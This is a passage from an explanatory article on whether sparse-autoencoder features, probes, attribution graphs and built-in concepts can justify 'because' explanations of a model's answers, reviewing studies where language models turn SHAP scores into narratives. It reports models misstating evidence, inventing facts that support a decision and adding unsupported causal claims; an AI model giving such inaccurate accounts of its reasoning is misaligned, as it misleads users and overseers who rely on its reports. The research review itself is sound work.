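Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which is spread over many directions and differs each time. Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1 and the rest consists of 100 entries of about 0.1 each, so that their combined norm is also about 1. If λ/2 is 0.4, the cue shrinks to 0.6 and almost all the other entries become zero. The autoencoder is left with a feature for "wait" that is active whenever the model reasons, and a labeller could easily call it "reasoning".

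Ma and colleagues then tested real features, taking the 100 whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45 and 90 percent of these features activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict because a single feature had to respond to reasoning however it was worded, and a group of features might do better.

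Probes can fail in the same way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that identified a model's type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source dataset, number of answer options and response length.

### What a probe predicts and what an intervention does

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) quantifies the difference between correlation and effect. Let H be the model's activation on a prompt and F(H) the model's output, which in this paper is the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit, Δ(H), to H. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, which varies from prompt to prompt.

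To find the change that a probe implies, a researcher measures the feature's score s on many prompts, fits a straight line through the outputs, and multiplies its slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score:

ρ = [cov(s, F) / var(s)] × (average change in s).

The effect of the intervention depends on the model's own sensitivity. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output would change if each entry of the activation changed slightly. Multiplying the edit by the gradient, entry by entry, and averaging the total over prompts gives the first-order effect:

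α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)].

Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution, and a computer needs only one backward pass through the model per prompt to calculate it. They prove that the two quantities differ by exactly three terms:

ρ − α = (Stein residual) + (omitted-variable term) − (edit-gradient covariance).

The Stein residual arises when the slope across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity at each prompt. The omitted-variable term arises when the score varies with something the edit doesn't change, as with a shared cause. The edit-gradient covariance arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most or least sensitive. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column shows the average change in output from making the whole edit.

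| Source of the difference | Activation across prompts | Output F | Edit | ρ | α | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | two equal entries (x₁ = x₂) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

In the second row, x₁ predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Because α describes the effect of small edits, it can be wrong when the edit is large and the output is nonlinear. The third row is an example, and there the probe happens to be right.

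More data of the same kind may not help. An edit can move the activation in directions in which the activations from ordinary prompts don't vary, and those prompts provide no evidence of how the output changes in those directions. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, the observations are then consistent with the edit having an effect of any size, positive or negative. In their tests, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation, partly because each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members.

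The experiments tested GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single feature had any effect, predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from the probe.

That is worse than a coin toss, but the probe did not usually predict the wrong sign. It covered only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted each of these as a miss. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely had this problem, but their sign still differed from that of α in about 16 percent of cases for Llama and in 34 to 54 percent for the other models.

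In one example, the prompt is "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, a recent feature-importance method that accounts for dependence between features, selected 39 features as relevant to such questions. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. On a standardised scale, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd. The actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

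A display of the top few features would therefore have included one with almost no effect on this answer and left out one that mattered. "Turkish" also became more likely without the 23rd feature, so "I said Turkish because of this feature" would be wrong even though the feature had a causal effect.

Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration. The gradients failed on a similar question about Italy, when the researchers removed two sets of features, ten at a time. Both times, the gradients predicted that "Italian" would become more likely, but it became less likely.

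### Inside a probe that does find a cause

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the features that best match the direction may not cause that effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the direction had a causal role.

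The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the direction down. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe and then by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" scores was to each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were still not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

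Ablating the shared features flipped 13 percent of answers with a set of 16 and up to 27 percent with a set of 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. Ablating the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent of answers flipped for shared features versus 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one task.

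The probe still helped find causes. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by both activity and alignment, and these flipped 17.6 percent of answers. The 16 features chosen for high sensitivity alone flipped 5.4 percent. This fits the formula for α, which multiplies sensitivity by the size of the edit. Removing a rarely active feature changes little, even if the model is very sensitive to it.

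A causal effect does not confirm what a label means, either. In one test, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. If the features carried the model's representation of truth, one might expect flips in both directions. Instead, they pushed the model towards saying "True", which is a narrower role than the name "truth probe" suggests.

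### Partial causes and misleading null results

Some labelled features do have the effect their label suggests. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features that each correspond to one token. In six models, ablating such a feature lowered the model's score for that token. However, the strength of the evidence depended on the autoencoder. A token's feature could be necessary in one autoencoder and redundant in another trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing selected groups of features lowered accuracy on various tasks by 4 to 82 percentage points, more than removing equally active control features did.

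A feature can also contribute to an answer that the model would have given anyway. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined GPT-2 features that respond to particular names, using a task in which the model must choose the right one of two names. The right name's raw score was 3.71 higher than the wrong name's, and ablating the right name's feature reduced this lead by 0.67 on average. GPT-2 still chose correctly 98 percent of the time with fifteen such features removed together. Each feature affected the score, but "it chose this name because of this feature" would usually be false if it means that GPT-2 would have chosen differently without the feature.

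An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the model ignored the feature, because other parts of the model can compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can therefore underestimate a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main components first and then looking for others that have become important. A clear effect is therefore stronger evidence about a label than the lack of one. But even a clear effect is evidence about the edited model, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that explaining the unmodified computation requires more evidence.

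### The refinancing advice with features removed

Suppose researchers have the assistant answer the same refinancing message many times, then repeat this with one feature ablated at a time. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Chance that the assistant advises against the loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.80 |
| "Financial risk" removed | 0.52 |
| "Elderly user" removed | 0.79 |
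| A random, similarly active feature removed | changes by 0.01 to 0.02 |

The two labels had fairly similar scores in the assistant's context, 0.82 for "financial risk" and 0.61 for "elderly user", but very different effects. Removing "financial risk" lowers the chance that the assistant advises against the loan by 0.28, far more than any random removal. It is a reason for the advice, though not the only one, because the assistant still advises against the loan about half the time without it. Removing "elderly user" changes the chance by 0.01, no more than removing a random feature does. This test therefore doesn't support the assistant's sentence "I advised against the loan because I saw you as elderly", even though the user is 74 and the label is correct.

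The assistant could not truthfully claim that the user's age made no difference, either. Earlier layers may already have used the user's age to work out the financial risk, so removing "elderly user" at a later layer would not undo that effect. A second feature, such as one for retirement, could also have compensated for the removal. The researchers could test whether age mattered by changing only the age in the message and seeing whether the advice changes.

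## Ways to test a label before it is shown

Changing the age in the refinancing message would show whether the user's age affected the answer, but not whether the "elderly user" feature contributed to that effect. To justify a "because" sentence about the feature, software has to estimate or observe the feature's effect on the answer. Methods for doing this range from one extra calculation per answer to training a new kind of model.

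### Screening the listed features

The software first needs a single number, F, that stands for the answer. For the loan, F could be the model's score for "wait" minus its score for "refinance" at the point where the reply commits to one of them. A backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, then gives the gradient g_t of F at each token t, and ablating feature j should change F by about

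−Σ_t z_jt (d_j · g_t),

where z_jt is the feature's activation at token t and d_j is its direction. One backward pass serves every feature on the list, because only the multiplication differs. It takes roughly twice as much computation as reading the conversation once.

These estimates usually have the right sign for a single ablation. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the change in nearly all cases, but at five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half. An ablation removes no more than the feature's current activation at each token, so it normally stays within the reliable range, but the errors can add up when the software removes many features together.

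A large estimate supports only a tentative explanation, such as "financial risk may have contributed". Estimates are mainly useful for choosing which features to ablate.

### Removing a feature from one answer

An ablation measures a feature's effect directly instead of estimating it. The software feeds the conversation and the finished reply back through the model, removes the feature's contribution at every token, and records how much less probable the reply becomes. The text already exists, so the model can process all of it at once, which is much faster than writing a new reply. The software should leave in place the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Otherwise the autoencoder's errors would count as effects of the feature.

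For comparison, the software repeats the measurement on, say, 19 randomly chosen features that are also active in the conversation, scaling each edit to the same size. If "elderly user" were no more important than these, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect and passing the test. Testing three labels this way, with 19 random features each, takes 61 runs, including the unedited one. If all three labels were unimportant and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 14 percent of the time.

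Passing this test supports the claim "removing this feature made the reply less likely". To support the counterfactual claim "without it, I would have advised you differently", the software must have the model write a new reply with the feature removed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the software must also reuse the same random numbers or collect several replies both with and without the feature. Each new reply takes as much computation as the original.

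Setting "elderly user" to zero when the user says they are 74 can mislead, because it may create an activation that no ordinary text produces. The model's output may then reflect that oddity more than the absence of the feature. Random controls catch general damage but not the effect of this conflict between the text and the edited feature. Replacing the feature's activation with its average value is less disruptive, but it compares the actual amount of the feature with a typical amount rather than with none. If ablating the feature and changing 74 to 40 in the message both shift the advice in the same direction, the evidence is much stronger than either result alone.

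### Dividing the credit between features

Removing features one at a time also misses how they interact. Suppose features a and b both have strength 1, and ablation sets a feature to 0.

| How the output depends on the features | Gradient estimate for removing a | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
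| Both are needed: a × b | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, b is a backup for a. Neither feature appears to matter when measured by the gradient or by single ablation, although together they produce the whole output. In the second row, each feature appears to account for the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the real total.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It gives each feature half the credit in both rows, which is fair, but a user who reads "half" cannot tell whether the advice would have changed without the feature. Exact values require a run for every combination of features, which means 8 runs for three labels and too many to run for a whole dictionary. In practice, people use approximations and shortcuts from a family of methods called SHAP.

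In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested one such shortcut on GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, then used SHAP to explain the probes. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. They measured the features' real effects by steering and ablating them and recording changes in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

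With a nonlinear probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the steering effects and did not reliably predict their direction. Attribution methods can therefore agree and still be wrong about the model, so a display should not present their agreement as confirmation.

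In another test, the researchers made known changes to the text. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished random features from those whose activation had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, even though GPT-2's preference moved the expected way in 77 percent of these cases. The researchers suggest that the effect of a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. That is another reason to distrust an ablation that shows no effect. The study covers one layer of one small model. Because SHAP explained the probes and not GPT-2, some of the errors may come from probes that relied on information GPT-2 ignored.

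### Tracing the path to an answer

An ablation can show that a feature mattered without showing what activated it or what it acted on. An attribution graph diagrams these connections for one output token. Its nodes are input tokens, features and possible outputs, and each arrow represents the direct effect of one node on another.

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin", because general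 damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state.

The intervention was necessary because the graph describes the original model only indirectly, through a replacement model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, builds this replacement with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The method also freezes the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The remaining effects between features are then linear, so software can calculate every arrow in the graph. But the largest replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the prompts.

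In the loan example, a confirmed graph could support a sentence such as "you mentioned a fixed pension, which activated 'financial risk', which led to the advice to wait". It could also show whether age affected the advice at an earlier layer, which ablating "elderly user" at a later layer cannot show. However, a graph with frozen attention does not explain why the model attended to the pension. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to include this.

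The path can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model whose circuit was known, that a transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and that the usual sparsity penalties encourage this. In the Dallas example, the same error would produce an arrow straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", with no "Texas" step to test. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

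Graphs also take a lot of work. Each one explains a single token, and a reply about a loan may have hundreds. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt. The open-source tool circuit-tracer, described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, calculates graphs automatically and lets users test them by setting features to chosen values. Even so, graphs are better suited to auditing selected answers than to explaining replies in a live chat.

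### Models with labelled concepts built in

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, trained a model to use a fixed list of labelled concepts instead of searching a finished model for features. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the open model, which has 8 billion parameters, and called it the first interpretable model able to trace any token to its input, concepts and training data. The company's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how software first attached 33,732 concept labels to passages of the training text.

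A concept layer just before the output splits the model's final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is the part made up of labelled concepts, û comes from about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output step is linear, so each token's raw score, or logit, is the sum of separate contributions. A labelled concept c contributes

k_c (K_c · W_y)

to the logit of token y. The number k_c, between 0 and 1, measures how active the concept is, K_c is its direction, and W_y is the token's list of output weights. The contribution to a passage is the sum over its tokens.

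The model needs unlabelled concepts because no list covers everything in a text. It learns them from whatever the labelled concepts leave unexplained, and a training penalty discourages the two groups from encoding the same information. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets an unlabelled concept by looking at the tokens its direction promotes most, so the concept's name is again a guess made after training. Guide Labs reports that the two groups together supply 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions, but does not separate out the ​labelled share in that figure. The rest comes from ε. Leaving it out would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but smaller models trained without ε performed clearly worse.

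Users can see the contributions in Clarity, a chatbot the company opened to invited users in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel called "Explanations" that lists the most common concepts in a chat. Clicking a passage shows the concepts behind it and similar passages from the training data. Users can also amplify or suppress a concept and compare the two replies.

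In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the refinancing case, a user asks "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" The leading concepts for a passage of the reply are "Risk and Danger", at 0.017, and "Investing and Capital Markets", at 0.011. But the top five also include "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These probably reflect the reply's numbered list and its use of "you", which are matters of wording, not reasons for the advice.

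Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a concept can add a lot to one word's logit without favouring that word over another. Suppose the model chooses "wait", and the concept "elderly user" adds 0.30 to the logit of "wait" and 0.29 to that of "refinance". The concept favours "wait" by only 0.01, and a display meant to explain the choice should show that difference rather than the 0.30.

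### Whether the built-in names are right

The contributions in Steerling-8B are exact, but that isn't evidence that the concept names are correct. The remainder ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, and they would still add up if someone shuffled all the names.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objected that training the layer to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The layer's position partly supports this objection. The model computes its concept activations from its final activation, after all the earlier layers have finished. The concept "Risk and Danger" may therefore be active because those layers have already produced a warning, in which case the concept helps word the warning but did not cause it.

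A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, which is called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but the name would leave out part of the reason for that effect. Ordinary language-model training encourages leakage because predictions improve when concepts carry any useful information, whether or not it matches their names.

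During part of the training, the company replaces the model's own concept activations with the correct labels so that extra information cannot pass through. In an experiment on smaller models, fully phasing out this replacement did not change language performance, but the match between the concepts' names and the tokens they promoted fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. This score measures leakage only indirectly, since a concept can promote the right words and still carry extra information.

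In a demonstration by Plant and Guo, Clarity described a computer scientist as a man, but the description became gender-neutral when they suppressed the concept named "Person-Role Nouns". The concept may have carried information about gender that its name doesn't mention, or the model may simply have avoided the nouns and pronouns that express gender. It is hard to tell which from outside the model.

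Guide Labs accepts that a correct contribution does not guarantee a correct name, and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. It says it fixed the names before training and then tested them. In a blind study, eight people rated how well various names fitted the words most typical of 34 concepts. The company's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the labels of similar concepts 2.72. These ratings support the labels as descriptions of the training text, but not of what the trained model encodes. Two other tests provide evidence about the model. It detected labelled concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962, and a language-model judge rated the match between names and promoted tokens at an average of 3.77 out of 5, which leaves room for many poor names among the 33,732.

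The company also points to steering. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) added 100 concepts, one at a time, to the model's replies to 20 prompts. The judge's score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while its quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. These results show that adding a concept usually brings its topic into the text, which answers part of the forum objection, but not that the concept was responsible for a reply the model wrote without steering.

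To test an explanation that names a concept, someone would have to remove the concept, and removal has side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their probability. The company now blocks such increases, which keeps the text readable. But the edited model then differs from the original by more than the missing concept, so comparing the two is a weaker test of the explanation.

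Built-in concepts take less work to test. Researchers can check each name once and reuse the result for every answer, and calculating the concepts' contributions takes almost no extra computation. To test whether a concept changed the advice, they still have to intervene before the final layer and have the model write a new reply. More of the work comes earlier, because a company has to train the model this way from the start. Guide Labs expects weaker guarantees from fine-tuning an existing model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 48.2 to 67.3 percent. The developers of those six models used 2 to 16 times as much computation to train them.

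## How language models turn labels into reasons

Suppose nobody has tested the labels, and a user asks why the assistant advised against refinancing. The assistant has the line "financial risk 0.82, elderly user 0.61, formal tone 0.40" in its context and must turn it into sentences. It will probably leave out "formal tone", which would be an odd reason to avoid a loan. It has to mention one of the other two labels first, and the user may take the order as a ranking. To connect age with borrowing, it might add that a retired person has less time to repay, and it joins the parts with "because". The list contains only three names and three numbers, so the assistant supplies both the connection and the "because".

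### Accounts written from SHAP scores

Researchers have not tested this directly, but they have studied a close parallel. A predictive model makes a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan, and a language model uses SHAP scores to explain the decision to them. Each score estimates the Shapley value of one input to the predictive model, such as the applicant's income. This value is a signed number for how far the input moved the prediction above or below the average prediction.

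Most of the differences between the two cases make the SHAP task easier. The meanings of the inputs are known, because "loan duration" is a column in a table, whereas a feature's label may be wrong. SHAP scores also estimate each input's effect on the prediction, and their signs show whether it counted for or against the applicant. The figure 0.61 for "elderly user" shows neither, so a model that explains its own answer has to guess the direction. The SHAP task might be harder in one respect, because the SHAP writer did not make the decision, while a model that explains itself might have some further access to how it reached its answer.

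Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on this task in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained a random forest, a predictive model that averages many decision trees, on each of four public datasets. One forest refused credit to loan applicants in 1970s Germany. For the other three, the researchers attached hypothetical decisions to the forests' predictions. If a forest predicted that an employee in Saudi Arabia would leave, for instance, the decision was to deny that employee a promotion. The other two decisions were to send Portuguese secondary-school students to remedial classes and to reject law school applicants.

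The researchers took 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable decision. Each language model received the person's details, typical details of people with the favourable decision, the predicted probability, the cut-off, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. It had 250 words to explain the decision to the person. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each text, and software compared the claims with the original list. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

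The table gives the share of claims that matched the list. "Value" covers the person's own details, such as a 48-month loan. "Sign" covers the direction in which each input pushed the decision, and "rank" covers the inputs' order of importance.

| Model | Value (percent) | Sign (percent) | Rank (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
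| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

All five models copied values fairly well, but the two small ones got the direction wrong for about a quarter of the inputs. The more expensive models were generally more accurate. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer models may have less trouble. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 31B, SHAP scores for diabetes and stroke predictions. With a plain prompt, both models reported the sign and rank correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The task may have been easier because medical risk factors such as age and blood sugar usually affect risk in the direction people expect. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that most of the models' errors in their study occurred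 where the scores were surprising.

### Errors that make the story more plausible

In 86 percent of the sign errors, the models presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models made this error for 51 to 59 percent of favourable inputs, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

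Some of these errors arise because the language model's expectations override the data. In the Saudi dataset, having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". In the German data, three details that sound bad helped applicants: having no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history classed as "critical". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described these correctly in 80 to 94 percent of cases, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

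An error of this kind can affect some groups more than others even when the model does not use group membership. About 53 percent of the women in the Saudi sample had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of the men. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave the right direction for the most important input in 37 percent of women's cases and 70 percent of men's. There was a similar gap between age groups, and when the researchers relabelled young employees as older without changing anything else, accuracy hardly changed.

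In other cases, the language model's explanation misstates the facts in a way that supports the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three listed inputs pointed towards passing. Both Mistral models described some of these inputs as risks, and their explanations for students who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini's explanations for the Saudi employees went further. They described people who had outside job offers as having few, and added that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

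The instructions probably encouraged such inventions, because the researchers told each model to explain why the person had received the decision. The language model could still have answered the student truthfully. It knew that the cut-off for remedial classes was a predicted failure risk of only 10 percent, so it could have said that the main factors were in the student's favour, but that the school sends anyone with a risk above 10 percent to extra classes. The refinancing assistant would be in a similar position if the software listed only "formal tone" and "polite greeting". If the user asked why, the honest reply would be that the list doesn't contain a reason.

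One result is especially close to the "elderly user" label. The researchers sometimes included attributes such as age, sex and health in the person's details and stated that the predictive model had not used them. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health in 28 percent of its texts for students in poor health, compared with 2 percent for those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. Changing only the health label from good to bad raised the share of texts that mentioned health from 2 to 44 percent. So GPT-4o-mini gave the label as a reason in some explanations, even though it had been told that the label played no part in the decision. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large also used health in this way, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did not.

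A model that never misuses a label may still write differently when given one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38 percent of non-white law school applicants that their race and gender had played no role, but only 12 percent of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10 percent. The assurance was true, but it took up space. Texts that contained it mentioned 10.7 percent of the applicant's less important details, compared with 23.6 percent for texts without it.

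### One loan application in detail

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that predicts loan defaults and passes the main drivers of each prediction to a language model. They told it to translate the drivers into plain words without inferring anything, and set it to always choose the most probable word. Then they compared one of its texts with the scores it was based on.

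The applicant was a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicted a 94 percent chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest driver, with a score of +0.33, but the language model's explanation omitted it. The explanation listed four other factors as increasing the risk. Renting did increase it, but the other three slightly lowered it: the venture (−0.07), income (−0.06) and age (−0.01). Age was not among the four main drivers in the prompt.

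This is a single case, and Pratama and Tseng point out that it can't show how often such failures happen. The language model was also phi-2, a 2023 Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny and old by current standards. The case does show that careful instructions don't always prevent these failures. Removing randomness didn't help either, because the model then produced the same wrong text each time.

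Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2 fell back on common beliefs about credit, for example that ventures are risky. They also note that the prompt didn't show how consistently each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Income raised it for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction held for only 53 of the 100 applicants they examined. A line of feature labels has the same gap, since it gives each feature's strength but not how consistently the feature affects answers.

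### What an automatic checker fixed

Misreporting is fairly easy to correct because software can compare the text with the list it came from. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that does this in a loop.

1. A language model, the narrator, writes an explanation of a prediction from its four largest SHAP scores.
2. A second language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each input from the text.
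3. A simple program compares these with the SHAP scores and lists the mismatches.
4. The narrator revises the text, and the cycle repeats.

The experiment started with 100 explanations from DeepSeek-V3, taken from the worst of four runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, two revisions reduced the number of explanations with an error from 30 to 3. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8 to 100 percent and rank accuracy from 90.5 to 99 percent. These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the same extraction step guided the revisions and measured the result, so any error it missed would count as correct.

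The results got worse when He and Martens added another model to improve the flow of the text. After two revisions, 28 of the 100 texts still had errors, and rank accuracy had dropped to 86 percent. The added model's suggestions sometimes grouped similar inputs together, which changed their order, or reversed an effect to fit common sense. For example, a lack of family support had counted in one student's favour, which looks like a mistake.

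Musicco and colleagues also used a reviewing model, which caught an error caused by a heading. A text for a patient listed all the main inputs under "Why the model said that", although high blood pressure and gender had pushed the prediction the other way. The heading presented those two inputs as reasons for the prediction, which was wrong even if every statement below it was accurate.

### A correct report with an added cause

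The assistant can make two errors with a list of labels. It can misreport the list, for instance by saying that "elderly user" was the strongest feature when it wasn't. It can also report the list correctly but add a causal claim that the list doesn't support. The assistant makes the second error if it says "I advised against the loan because I saw you as elderly" when the feature was active but had no effect on the advice. Checking this statement against the list wouldn't reveal the error, because the label is there and the user is 74.

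Texts that pass every check on rank, sign and value often contain such additions. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a loan explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scored 100 percent on all three. It included the claim that a low account balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments over time". The SHAP score shows only that the balance raised the predicted risk. The random forest compares numbers with thresholds it learned from old records, so the language model added the concerns. The explanation also recommended a loan of about 18 months instead of 48 as the best way to improve the chances of approval. This claim about an intervention may well be true, but the language model had only the scores and could not test it by running the forest again with 18 months.

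He and Martens' checker let similar additions through. One of their datasets is used to predict whether a football team will have the man of the match. In a text that passed the check, the language model correctly wrote that 22 fouls had lowered the team's chances. It then attributed the fouls to poor discipline and added that this may have disrupted the team's play and made a bad impression. The data include the number of fouls but nothing about discipline or impressions.

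A report can mislead even if the language model adds nothing to it. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an applicant's history of default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs by importance, so an explanation based on the scores would leave it out. But the lender's loan grade, one of the two most important inputs, already reflects earlier defaults. Naming the grade would describe the predictive model accurately but hide one reason the applicant got a bad grade. The label "financial risk" could hide the user's age in the same way.

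In medicine, too, a model can copy text accurately and still claim more than the text supports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from official guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotation fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. In nearly all the other cases, it supported part of the claim. GPT-5.4 quoted about as accurately, but 75.6 percent of its claims had full support.

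Most of the material first counted as unsupported did have support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When the researchers searched those sections, they found quotations that raised the model's share of fully supported claims to 85.1 percent. An assistant with feature labels has no such source to search. If the labels don't show that the user's age affected the advice, the evidence would have to come from an experiment such as an ablation.

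A checker could look for causal claims directly. Musicco and colleagues instruct their reviewing model to check that each text describes "model behavior, not diagnosis or causation", but they did not measure how many causal claims it caught. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, object to translating scores into smooth prose at all, because it hides uncertainty and disagreement between methods. They would rather have the language model argue against the explanation and offer other readings of the scores, but they have not tested how well this works.

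### How correlations become causes in summaries and advice

Language models also overstate evidence when they summarise or rewrite other people's findings. The studies below measure different kinds of overstatement, only some of which involve causal claims.

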